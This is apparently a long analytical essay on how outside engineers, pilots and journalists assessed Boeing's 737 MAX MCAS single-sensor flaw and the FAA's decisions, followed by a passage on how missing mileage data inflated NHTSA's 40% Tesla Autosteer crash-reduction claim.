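By mid-November, anyone could read how MCAS worked. The Air Current, an aviation news site, published *What is the Boeing 737 Max Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System?*, which drew on questions and answers that Southwest Airlines had given its pilots. It reported that MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees. Southwest also said the manual left MCAS out because the system was meant for conditions so unusual that "a pilot should never see the operation of MCAS".

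### Peter Lemme's argument about the single sensor

Peter Lemme, a consultant on aircraft communications, had once worked on flight controls at Boeing. His first job there was on a pitch control system for the 757 and 767, in which two computers exchanged sensor readings and raised a fault if they disagreed. He spent all his time on that system testing what happened when inputs and outputs failed. He had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, but no access to Boeing's documents on the 737 MAX.

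Lemme first wrote about the crash on his blog, satcom.guru, in a post he revised on 13 November. The post explained stabilizer trim on older Boeing aircraft, and he admitted that it did not show why the problem was limited to the 737 MAX. He published his main analysis on the blog within days (2018). In it, he asked how severe Boeing's engineers must have judged an MCAS failure to be to end up with this design.

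Lemme separated two ways MCAS could fail. It could fail to activate when needed, which would have little effect on most flights because airliners are not supposed to get near a stall. It could also activate when it was not needed and move the stabilizer without the pilot's input. Lemme graded the second failure as hazardous, one class below catastrophic, because the pilot had to stop the movement quickly or lose control of the aircraft. He thought this time pressure mattered more than the extra workload.

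Even well-written software gives a wrong command if its input is wrong, so the command can be no more reliable than the vane that senses the input. Lemme judged that a single sensor would be "difficult to justify" for any failure classed as worse than major. A vane that only just meets the failure-rate limit for the major class fails a hundred times too often for the next class, hazardous.

Lemme therefore inferred that Boeing had classed a false MCAS command as a major failure, and he suspected that it had counted on the cutout switches to justify this milder class. He also guessed that the design came from the speed trim system, which had used a single channel since an earlier generation of the 737. Twenty years of service without a significant incident would have made that look safe. MCAS copied the single channel but relied on the angle-of-attack vane, and pulling back on the column no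 longer stopped it. If he was right, Boeing had made the "proven in use" mistake that members of the Bielefeld list had discussed in 2013.

His proposed remedy was to have the aircraft's second flight computer monitor the command and shut it down if the sensors disagreed.

#### How long a crew had

Lemme also estimated how quickly MCAS could drive the stabilizer to its limit. He assumed that it moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second in bursts of about ten seconds, with five-second pauses between them, and that the crew did nothing. He got about 55 seconds starting from 8 units on the cockpit's trim scale, and about 35 seconds starting from 4.

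Both of Lemme's times seem too long. On the previous 737 model, the scale had about 17 units for about 17 degrees of travel, so one unit is roughly one degree. Moving the stabilizer 8 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second takes about 30 seconds, or three bursts, and the two pauses between them bring the total to 40 seconds. Moving it 4 degrees takes 15 seconds plus one pause, or 20 seconds in all. Lemme's answers are each longer by 15 seconds, the length of one burst and one pause, so he may have started the clock a cycle early. His example is also simplified, because Boeing's bulletin said the five-second wait began when a pilot released the trim switches. But he did call the scenario "fabricated", and the corrected times support his argument better because they leave the crew less time.

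#### Caveats and later edits

Lemme warned readers that his information was unofficial and might be inaccurate. He did not know whether MCAS used one processor or two, and he assumed it worked like speed trim. In one passage he conceded that, with the cutout switches, the hardware was probably good enough even for a hazardous failure. He was confident that Boeing's engineers had met their certification obligations "without reservation", which now seems much too generous.

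Lemme may also have understated the severity. He reserved "catastrophic" for failures with no hope of recovery, such as a wing breaking off. The official category is broader and includes a false activation unless the crew can be relied on to stop it. He did write that the failure could be catastrophic without timely action.

Lemme's post carries a revision stamp of 10:18 pm on 16 November 2018, but its footer links to his later posts about the Ethiopian crash, so he changed at least the footer after 10 March 2019. He may have changed the rest too, but the text reads as if he wrote it in November, because he still hopes that searchers will find Lion Air's cockpit voice recorder, which they did in January. An archived copy from 2018 would show whether he changed the text later.

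Later in November, Indonesian investigators showed their parliament some of the data from the flight recorder. Lemme annotated it step by step in another post on satcom.guru (2018), last revised on the 27th. The left vane had read much higher than the right even while the aircraft was taxiing. Lemme counted 26 times that MCAS pushed the nose down and a pilot brought it back up. The captain then seems to have handed control to the first officer, who made only brief corrections, and MCAS moved the stabilizer by more than four units in two bursts. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault and apparently used the cutout switches.

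### Whether pilots could be the backup

The earlier crew's success supported Boeing's position that the existing checklist was enough. Several outsiders looked at the same evidence and doubted it.

Shem Malmquist, a 777 captain and accident investigator, published the essay *The AOA Problem* on 19 November, and a PPRuNe member reposted it three days later. Malmquist (2018) observed that the bad sensor would also set off a false stall warning. After an Air France crash in 2009, airlines had trained pilots to take stall warnings seriously even when the aircraft seemed to be flying normally. A crew might therefore accept the nose-down movement as the right response to a stall. Malmquist thought people who found the answer obvious were judging with hindsight.

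Malmquist proposed an alert to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed. Boeing was supposed to fit one to every 737 MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, less than a fifth of the fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017. The only public hint was a phrase in brackets in its November bulletin, which listed the alert among the possible symptoms "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Malmquist's suggestion was sound, but he could not have known that Boeing already believed it had to provide the alert.

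Indonesia's preliminary report came out on 28 November, and Bjorn Fehrm analysed it the same day for Leeham News, an aviation site, in *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report* (Fehrm, 2018). He noticed that even the captain who had saved the previous flight had not recorded a trim runaway. That captain had reported unreliable airspeed, altitude readings that disagreed, and speed trim running in the wrong direction, and had tried the cutout switches and found that they helped. Fehrm concluded that the situation had not clearly called for the runaway checklist, and predicted that MCAS would not rely on a single unchecked sensor for long. When a reader asked about the logic of such designs, he recommended Lemme's blog.

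Lemme had been surprised that the FAA's directive did not warn pilots that pulling back on the column would no longer stop the trim, and he thought one of its phrases implied the opposite. On 29 November the *Washington Post* brought this change to a much larger audience. *Pilots 'completely in the dark' on 737 control override lack* (Timberg, Gregg and Halsey, 2018) quoted a spokesman for American Airlines' pilots who said nobody had told them about it. Boeing replied that it had discussed the system's "flight control functionality" with more than 60 airlines since 2016.

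### What Boeing and the FAA knew that winter

On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union and rejected the description of MCAS as a single point of failure, arguing that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". They also said Boeing was considering several changes, including limiting MCAS to one activation, and might finish them in about six weeks.

Six days later the FAA estimated how many more crashes to expect. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over about 30 years, in a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft, if its directive stayed in force but MCAS was not changed.

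If one pilot in 100 fails to prevent a crash after a false activation, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations, or 50 a year. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, as in the earlier example, the crash rate is about one per 29 million flight hours, some 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019. Its own risk estimate was less alarming over such a short period, with far fewer aircraft in service. The worldwide fleet reached 387 in March. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, a fleet of that size flying for seven months would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of another crash.

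But that figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about pilots. If one in ten pilots failed instead of one in 100, the chance would be about one in five. To make this estimate, the FAA had to put a number on crew error, which it considers infeasible in certification. Only two crews were publicly known to have faced the fault, and one of them had crashed.

Outsiders could not check this reasoning, because the FAA did not publish the estimate. Even Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, later told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he and other FAA officials told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

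On 17 December Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. Boeing acknowledged that its hazard table still used the system's preliminary limits instead of those of the certified design. It had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing maintained that none of this broke any rule, and in February the FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft review.

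### What the Seattle Times got from engineers

Meanwhile, the *Seattle Times* reporter Dominic Gates was learning what was in the safety assessment by talking to current and former engineers who had worked on the evaluations or knew the document. They spoke anonymously to protect their jobs at the FAA and elsewhere. The newspaper sent the specifics to Boeing and the FAA on about 6 March, four days before the Ethiopian crash and 11 days before it published the story on 17 March. The Pulitzer Prizes (2020) reproduces the article among the work that won the paper its award for national reporting.

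| | Boeing's assessment | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stabilizer movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | Not taken into account | Possible after every correction by the pilot |
| Severity of a false activation | Major in normal flight, hazardous in a banked, descending spiral | Led to the loss of two aircraft and everyone on board |
| Expected pilot response | Recognise a runaway stabilizer and use the cutout switches | One Lion Air crew used the switches without reporting a runaway, and the next crashed |

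The stabilizer could move just under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction. One activation at the assessed limit would have used about an eighth of that range and lasted about two seconds. At the real limit, two activations were enough to use all of it. If a crew interrupted the first activation as it ended but never moved the stabilizer back, it would reach the end of its nose-down range in around 24 seconds.

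The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later established why the numbers differed. Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabilizer further. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the manual, and an FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign.

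Lemme's inference from November had been close. Boeing had graded a false activation in normal flight as major, a class for which a single sensor is usually acceptable. But it had graded a false activation during an extreme manoeuvre as hazardous, and a former Boeing engineer told the newspaper that a system in that class typically needs at least two separate inputs. The design was therefore questionable even by Boeing's own grading. Lemme was the only engineer Gates quoted by name, and he repeated the argument from his blog: "A hazardous failure mode depending on a single sensor, I don't think passes muster".

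Boeing replied on 16 March that the FAA had considered the "final configuration and operating parameters" of MCAS. It complained of "significant mischaracterizations" in the story but did not address the flaws in detail. The FAA said it had followed its standard process and had been too busy that week to look into detailed inquiries.

The forums could not have produced this story. The higher limit had been public since November, when The Air Current printed it, but the 0.6-degree figure was in a document that only Boeing and regulators held. FAA engineers who had read the assessment were surprised when Boeing told airlines 2.5 degrees after the Lion Air crash, and one of them told the newspaper that no engineer there had known of the higher limit. A PPRuNe member who read the 2.5 figure had nothing to compare it with. Outsiders could also see that MCAS activated repeatedly, but they could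 not have known whether Boeing had analysed this, or that FAA managers had pressed their own engineers to hand more of the review to Boeing.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

By December almost nobody was defending the reliance on a single sensor. When the FAA issued its directive in November, it had already decided that the permanent fix would be a design change, and Fehrm also expected one. The remaining dispute was whether the aircraft should carry passengers in the meantime, and the outsiders had less to say about that. In his November posts, Lemme recommended a better design but didn't call for a grounding, and he left the cause of the crash to the investigators.

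Boeing held the best evidence about the interim risk. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that the company had told the FAA. Malmquist and Fehrm could argue that a real crew would be slow to understand what was happening, but they had no test result to prove it.

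Boeing's own engineers had asked the forum's question years before. In December 2015 an engineer authorised to act for the FAA wrote to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS "shuts down immediately". Engineers with access to the design could not get the question properly investigated, so a stranger on the internet had little chance, particularly as nobody at Boeing or the FAA had any duty to answer one.

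The FAA waited for new data even after the second crash. On 11 March it told foreign authorities that it had no basis for acting. By the next day China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft, but the FAA still saw "no systemic performance issues". On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the overlaid tracks of the two flights and told him that investigators in Ethiopia had found a part showing that the flaps were up, which is when MCAS can activate. Bahrami told the acting head of the agency that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so that afternoon, citing the evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data.

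The *Seattle Times* article appeared four days after the grounding, so it cannot have caused it. Publishing before the second crash might not have led the FAA to act, because Boeing had already told the agency on 17 December that the hazard table was out of date. Foreign regulators might have reacted differently. One FAA engineer told the newspaper that foreign regulators had also believed the limit was 0.6 degrees. After the Ethiopian crash, many of them grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

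## Boeing 737 MAX: errors, disputes and influence after the grounding

After regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, far more people began to comment on it, as programmers, market analysts and private pilots joined the engineers who had been arguing since the previous November. Newspapers had by then published the main points of Boeing's safety assessment. Both crashes had already happened, but outsiders could still work out what had gone wrong and try to influence the redesign.

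### The Travis article

Gregory Travis, a software developer who flies his own Cessna, wrote one of the most widely shared accounts. He posted it on Medium on 7 April as *The Case of the 737 MAX* (Travis, 2019). On 18 April a version appeared in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional society for engineers.

Travis argued that Boeing had fitted engines too big for the 737 and had to move them up and forward, so the nose rose when pilots added power. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings also produced lift that pushed the nose higher still. He called the airframe "dynamically unstable" and said Boeing had covered up the problem with cheap software, MCAS. He said the software depended on a single unreliable sensor, and that Boeing kept quiet about it so that airlines would not have to retrain their pilots. His own $20,000 autopilot compared its sensors and switched itself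 off if their readings differed. He thought the people who wrote MCAS were "terribly far out of their league". He also blamed the FAA for relying on engineers employed by manufacturers, and programmers for a habit of releasing unfinished work and fixing it later.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier called Travis's article the best analysis of the software causes he had read, in *Excellent Analysis of the Boeing 737 Max Software Problems* (Schneier, 2019). Johnny Wallflower (2019) shared the article on the forum MetaFilter in *A normal failure*, which drew 164 comments. Slashdot's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer* drew 388 comments. Auerback's *Boeing Might Represent the Greatest Indictment of 21st-Century Capitalism* described Travis as a "veteran commercial pilot", which he had not claimed to be.

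Within hours of Schneier's post, a commenter who had spent five years writing flight-control software objected that the code probably did exactly what its specification required. Another explained that a separate team of system engineers would have decided how many sensors to use. Travis joined the discussion that afternoon. He said he had written the article in March and had since come to believe that Boeing deliberately chose a single input to avoid having to train pilots. He still asked whether programmers should have refused to build it. Schneier added a link to a rebuttal eight days later, but people who had read only the magazine would have missed both the discussion and the link.

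### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin, who helped found the Bielefeld list, replied to Travis point by point in the Risks Digest (2019). The next day he told the list about the reply in *IEEE Spectrum article on the Boeing 737 MAX* (Ladkin, 2019).

| Travis's claim | Ladkin's reply | Which was right |
|---|---|---|
| Adding power raises the nose more than on earlier 737s | Nobody has shown this. Thrust rose only slightly, and it may act through a shorter lever arm | Unsettled, but this was not why Boeing added MCAS |
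| The aircraft is unstable and needs MCAS to prevent a stall | It is stable. MCAS exists to meet a rule about how heavy the control column feels | Ladkin |
| Angle-of-attack sensors fail "all the time" | They run for about 93,000 hours between unscheduled removals | Ladkin for one aircraft, Travis to some extent for a fleet |
| Other instruments, or a look out of the window, would expose a false reading | Those instruments do not sense angle of attack, and the view shows something else | Ladkin on the window, Travis in part on the instruments |
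| The programmers should have asked for a second sensor | Control engineers and safety engineers make that decision | Ladkin |

In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that let the aircraft fly again, the FAA confirmed Ladkin's account of what MCAS was for. It also found that the aircraft can fly and land safely with MCAS switched off, which would be hard to reconcile with Travis's description of the airframe.

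Flying instructors train students to avoid the mistake Travis made about the window. Looking out shows a pilot where the nose points relative to the horizon, whereas the angle of attack depends on the direction of the oncoming air. An aircraft with its nose level can still stall if it is sinking fast enough. But Ladkin was too dismissive about the instruments. A computer can estimate the angle of attack from other measurements, and European regulators later asked Boeing for something similar.

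Peter Bishop (2019), in *IEEE Spectrum article on the Boeing 737 MAX*, told the Bielefeld list that a pilot might never meet a sensor failure in a career, though such failures would be quite common across a fleet. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year, with two vanes each, Ladkin's figure implies about 65 removals a year. Few of those would involve dangerous faults. Peter Lemme, the former Boeing engineer who had analysed the single sensor in November 2018, later counted 30 false high readings in 18 years across many Boeing models, none of which had caused a significant incident before MCAS.

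Travis was also wrong to think that nobody had asked about a second sensor, because Boeing's own engineers had questioned the reliance on one in 2015. But Ladkin set out only to correct technical errors and did not address Travis's main complaints. Boeing had indeed relied on one sensor, failed to compare it with the other and told pilots nothing. PPRuNe members had pointed out the reliance on one sensor the previous November. Like this one, most of Travis's correct points were already public, and he was wrong about most of what he added.

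### Where the engineering failed

Ladkin's early messages to the Bielefeld list were less reliable than his reply to Travis. On 14 March, the day after the FAA grounded the aircraft, list member Les Chambers wrote that both flights had shown the same "porpoising" motion. Ladkin urged caution in *B738M & B739M* (Ladkin, 2019). An aerodynamicist had told him privately that the Ethiopian flight's track looked like a growing oscillation, which a crew struggling against MCAS would not produce. He also saw a case for the FAA's earlier judgement that American airlines had adequate protection. By 8 April he was telling the list that the Ethiopian aircraft had also received a false angle-of-attack reading. His caution had been reasonable given the available data, but Chambers was closer to the truth.

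#### The missing failure analysis

On 19 March, Ladkin (2019) agreed with another member in *B737M MCAS* that the fault lay in the engineering of the whole system, not in any one part. He asked whether Boeing had raised the sensor to the top assurance level, and suspected it had not. Assurance levels run from A to E and specify how rigorously engineers must develop and check an item, with A for items whose failure could be catastrophic. In *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, Hampton and Daniels (2021) later linked the classification of MCAS failures as "major" to level C. At that level, they wrote, Boeing did not need a more detailed analysis of the effects of individual component failures.

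In April Ladkin wrote in *Boeing 737 Max Problems with Faulty AoA sensing* (Ladkin, 2019) that he was puzzled by Boeing's failure analysis. Engineers normally do a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists each possible failure and traces its consequences. Boeing must have done one, because pitch control is critical to flight. A false sensor reading is the obvious failure to start with, and on this aircraft it almost inevitably pushed the nose down. Ladkin concluded that someone had botched the analysis, but he could not see how.

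In October 2019, Lemme argued on Satcom Guru that Boeing had known one faulty vane could trigger MCAS repeatedly, but had discounted the danger based on an assumption about pilots and a questionable calculation. He drew on Indonesia's final accident report and the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities.

Boeing assumed that a pilot would counter a false activation within three seconds and then trim the aircraft back to normal, so the next activation would be no worse than the first. A pilot now had to use the thumb switch as well as pull back on the column, but Boeing allowed the same three seconds for both. Its simulator tests moved the stabilizer directly without reproducing the cause, so the pilots did not face the false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that a bad vane would also produce.

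The calculation concerned flight outside the normal range of conditions, where Boeing classed a false activation as hazardous. Boeing estimated that an aircraft spends only a thousandth of its time in those conditions, so it relaxed the usual limit of one in 10 million hours a thousandfold:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 hours.

This made the limit for the more serious failure ten times looser than the limit of one in 100,000 hours for a major one. A single sensor could meet both limits. The review panel objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was intended for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard practice. The division also treats the two events as independent, although a false MCAS command can itself push an aircraft out of normal flight. Lemme argued that without the discount, Boeing would have needed two sensors and two hardware paths.

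This was a much better explanation than outsiders could have given in 2018, but Lemme built it from official findings, so it had the same gaps. He still saw "no hiding of information" in the MCAS safety assessment. He wrote this a year before the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported how little Boeing had told the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

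#### Whether anyone had tested the assumption

List members discussed the pilots again in July 2020. Ladkin (2020) wrote in *At least PBL is now talking to me again* that Boeing had all the technical knowledge it needed by March 2016. He said the company had assumed that crews would recognise the symptoms, which was "right in the simulator and wrong in the real world". He had little patience with people from other fields who told aeronautical engineers how to do their jobs.

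Olwen Morgan (2020), a software engineer who had worked at an Airbus test facility, replied in the thread that if Boeing had not tested the assumption robustly, it could not claim to know that the system was safe. Morgan added that testers could have tried out crew reactions that nobody expected. Ladkin (2020) answered that test pilots already do this. They had found that if the pilot did not stop a false activation, it became hazardous after four seconds and catastrophic after ten.

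His evidence supports Morgan's argument better than his own. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in the simulator. Boeing had this result, which contradicted its assumption about response time, but kept the assumption anyway.

#### How much delegation mattered

Travis, among many others, blamed the FAA for letting Boeing's employees approve Boeing's work. Hampton and Daniels thought this was less unusual than it sounded, since European regulators have similar arrangements. They wrote that even before Boeing received its delegated powers, the FAA would not have directly taken part in audits of level C software from an established supplier.

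The FAA safety engineer Joe Jacobsen was certain that he and six to eight experienced colleagues would have caught the single-sensor flaw if Boeing had shown them the design, according to Slashdot's *'What the Truth Is'*, which summarises a *Seattle Times* report. He said so with hindsight, but the flaw was not subtle. His account is compatible with that of Hampton and Daniels, who were describing software audits rather than a design review. The hazard classification mattered in both accounts. By rating the failure as less severe than it was, Boeing also made it less likely that anyone outside the company would check the rating.

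#### The dispute over Daniels's paper

Dewi Daniels first analysed the crashes in a paper for a safety symposium in February 2020, before the House committee reported. In a 2022 paper, he and a co-author wrote that the MCAS software had implemented its requirements correctly, but that the requirements were wrong. They wanted engineers to write better requirements, using formal languages with unambiguous meanings.

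Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, objected that Daniels had left out human and organisational causes. These include "latent failures", such as poor decisions by senior managers that do no visible harm until something else goes wrong. This is a fair criticism of a narrowly technical paper, but Daniels had already widened his account in 2021, working with Paul Hampton. They described engineers' concerns that colleagues had dismissed, and a contract with one airline that could have cost Boeing $400 million if pilots had needed simulator training.

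The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy. Engineers can use a formal language to find requirements that contradict each other, but they cannot use it to discover that a frightened crew needs more than three seconds to react, or to persuade a manager to pay for simulator training.

### The case against the crews and the maintenance

Some commentators thought the pilots and airlines were mainly responsible. The journalist and former professional pilot William Langewiesche argued this at length in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2019. Congressman Sam Graves had told a hearing in May that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

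Some evidence supported this view. A repair shop had most likely miscalibrated Lion Air's replacement sensor by 21 degrees. The previous crew had survived the same fault, while the crew that crashed never completed the checklist for unreliable airspeed or used the cutout switches. The Ethiopian pilots did use the switches, but by then they were flying at more than 300 knots, and the air pressed so hard on the stabilizer that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated again.

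*Aviation Week* reported in May 2019 that an American 737 MAX crew had tried the Ethiopian scenario in a simulator. According to Hampton and Daniels, the first officer could not turn the trim wheel a full turn. Although the crew knew what was coming, they needed a "roller coaster" manoeuvre to eventually recover. In this manoeuvre, the pilot briefly eases off the column to take load off the stabilizer so that the wheel will move. The 737 MAX manual did not describe it. One of the pilots had learned it after the crashes from pages of an old 737-200 manual posted on a pilots' forum.

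Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, also tried the accident conditions in a simulator. He wrote that the emergencies first looked like unreliable speed and altitude readings, which masked MCAS, and that blaming the crews was wrong.

The official investigators did not settle on a single cause. Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the single sensor, the miscalibration, missing entries in the maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had forced the nose down, but said the report should have given more weight to the crew's performance.

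Better crews might well have saved both aircraft, but that is a weak defense of Boeing's safety claim, which had to hold for ordinary crews at airlines worldwide.

### What professional pilots discussed

Ladkin estimated that by 14 March the PPRuNe thread on the Ethiopian crash had about a thousand posts, of which a couple of dozen were helpful. He singled out two pseudonymous members, DaveReidUK for his quick analysis of flight-tracking data and FCeng84 for explaining clearly what MCAS was for. A reader who already understood aircraft could find the helpful posts, but a journalist or a member of Congress would have had trouble identifying them.

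Prahl, Leung and Chua (2022), in *Fight for flight*, used content analysis to identify the main topics in posts about the two accidents on a forum for professional pilots. They then examined the arguments as narratives and found three dominant ones: people and machines competing for control, so that whatever one gains the other loses; pilots surrendering to machines; and an "epidemic of mistrust".

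In these narratives, pilots were arguing about what automation was doing to their profession. That is useful to know, but it does not identify an engineering problem such as a faulty sensor or a wrong hazard grade. A study of themes also does not measure how many technical posts were correct, though it suggests that safety findings are likely to be a small part of a forum's conversation.

### The public consultation on the redesign

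The FAA published its proposed fix in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions, most of them from individuals. Respondents included pilots' unions, airlines, foreign regulators and the families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight.

The final rule in November differed from the proposal only "in minor respects". The FAA said it had adjusted two checklists after considering the public comments and its operational evaluations. It simplified the checklist for unreliable airspeed and corrected its grammar and typing errors, and corrected one typing error in the checklist for disagreeing altitude readings. The public comments may not account for all of these changes. Pilots from four regions had tried out the procedures in September, and the regulators running that evaluation had already identified three possible improvements to the airspeed checklist.

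Numerous commenters, including the families and the British Airline Pilots Association, wanted the design changed to include a third source of angle-of-attack data, but the FAA declined. A computer with two sensors can detect a disagreement but needs a third to tell which one is wrong, so that it can ignore that sensor and keep working. The FAA replied that MCAS did not need to keep working, because the new software switches it off for the rest of the flight if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, and the aircraft remains safe to fly.

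Two commenters wanted the control column to stop the stabilizer, as it had on earlier 737s. The FAA answered that MCAS would then never work, because pilots usually reach a high angle of attack by pulling on the column. Instead, the redesign limits MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high and prevents it from moving the stabilizer so far that pilots cannot control the aircraft with the column. A few other commenters had misunderstood the new design or asked for features it already had.

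The redesign closely resembles Lemme's November 2018 proposal. But Boeing was already considering changes to MCAS that month, and comparing two sensors is an obvious remedy for relying on one. The FAA did not credit him in its explanation. His clearest documented influence was on the press, since the *Seattle Times* quoted his argument and named him in its March 2019 investigation.

The FAA did credit a group of specialists it had chosen itself. Its Technical Advisory Board included experts from the Air Force, NASA and a government transport research centre, along with FAA staff who had not worked on the original certification. The agency said that the board's conclusions "directly informed" its decisions on MCAS, and that it had resolved every finding the board considered necessary to resolve before the aircraft returned to service. The board's members were independent of the original project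 but officially appointed to review the design. The House committee drew heavily on Boeing's internal documents and interviews with officials.

European and Canadian regulators also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, possibly one calculated from other instruments, but they did not require it before the aircraft returned to service. Lemme had suggested such a source in October 2019. The European regulators had their own reason for wanting one, though. They had evidence that a single sensor failure could leave pilots without flight guidance on certain approaches, and they banned the 737 MAX from flying those approaches.

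## Tesla's Autosteer crash statistic and the missing mileage

Before the second 737 MAX crash, outside engineers had to criticise Boeing without seeing its safety assessment. Randy Whitfield, who ran a small Maryland data analysis firm called Quality Control Systems, also lacked the underlying data when he doubted a crash statistic about Tesla cars. He sued the US government for the data and got it after almost two years.

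### The 40% claim

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Drivers have to watch the road while using Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation in June and closed it on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect.

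NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), compared how often airbags had gone off in Teslas before and after the cars received Autosteer. The agency wrote that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". According to a footnote, the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. NHTSA did not publish the crash counts and mileage used to calculate the rates.

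Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the sentence the same day. Fortune (2017) reported that the data supported Musk's view that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives. After another driver died using Autopilot in March 2018, Tesla said the government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. NHTSA had reported only that the rate was lower after installation. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2018), said Tesla's claims about the relative safety of its cars ranged from "lacking" to "ludicrous on their face".

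The journalist Edward Niedermeyer had already offered another explanation in March 2017, on the site Daily Kanban. Tesla had added automatic emergency braking a few months before Autosteer, and other research had found that emergency braking with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by about 40%. This could explain only part of the drop, because airbags also go off in many other kinds of crash. His objection was sensible, but without the data he couldn't know whether the drop was real.

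### The lawsuit

Whitfield asked NHTSA for the mileage and airbag data on 24 February 2017, under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency promised a reply by mid-April but did not send one, so he sued on 28 June. Three weeks later NHTSA refused his request, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm".

In September 2018 the judge declined to rule for either side without further proceedings. But she found the arguments for secrecy unconvincing, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. That firm's founder often works with Whitfield, and its account is openly hostile to NHTSA. The government released the data on 27 November, 641 days after the request. Whitfield published his reanalysis, Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*,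 on 8 February 2019. He declared no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors and had paid for the work himself.

### How lost miles can look like safer driving

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. If an analyst counts a car's crashes but not all of its miles, the rate comes out too high.

Suppose a carmaker sells two batches of cars and later sends both a steering update that has no effect on safety. Each batch drives 10 million miles before the update and 10 million after it, with ten airbag crashes in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles throughout. But the maker has no odometer readings for the second batch from before the update, so an analyst enters zero "before" miles for those cars while still counting their ten "before" crashes. The calculation becomes:

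- Before: 20 crashes ÷ 10 million miles = 2 per million miles.
- After: 20 crashes ÷ 20 million miles = 1 per million miles.

The crash rate seems to have halved, although nothing about the cars' safety has changed.

NHTSA made this mistake with the Tesla data. It had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. When the two readings matched, Whitfield could infer the exact mileage at installation. For most cars, the readings differed or at least one was missing. NHTSA counted miles up to the earlier reading as "before" and miles from the later reading as "after", and left out the miles in between.

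| What Tesla reported about installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching readings | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
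| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The bottom row gives NHTSA's result: 1.33 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a fall of 39%.

Where Tesla had reported neither mileage reading, NHTSA assumed that the car had come with Autosteer, but three of those cars had crashed before they received it. Another 15 "before" crashes involved cars that had only a later reading. These 18 crashes, about a fifth of the total, therefore had no corresponding mileage. Excluding only them changes the calculated drop in the crash rate from 39% to 22%.

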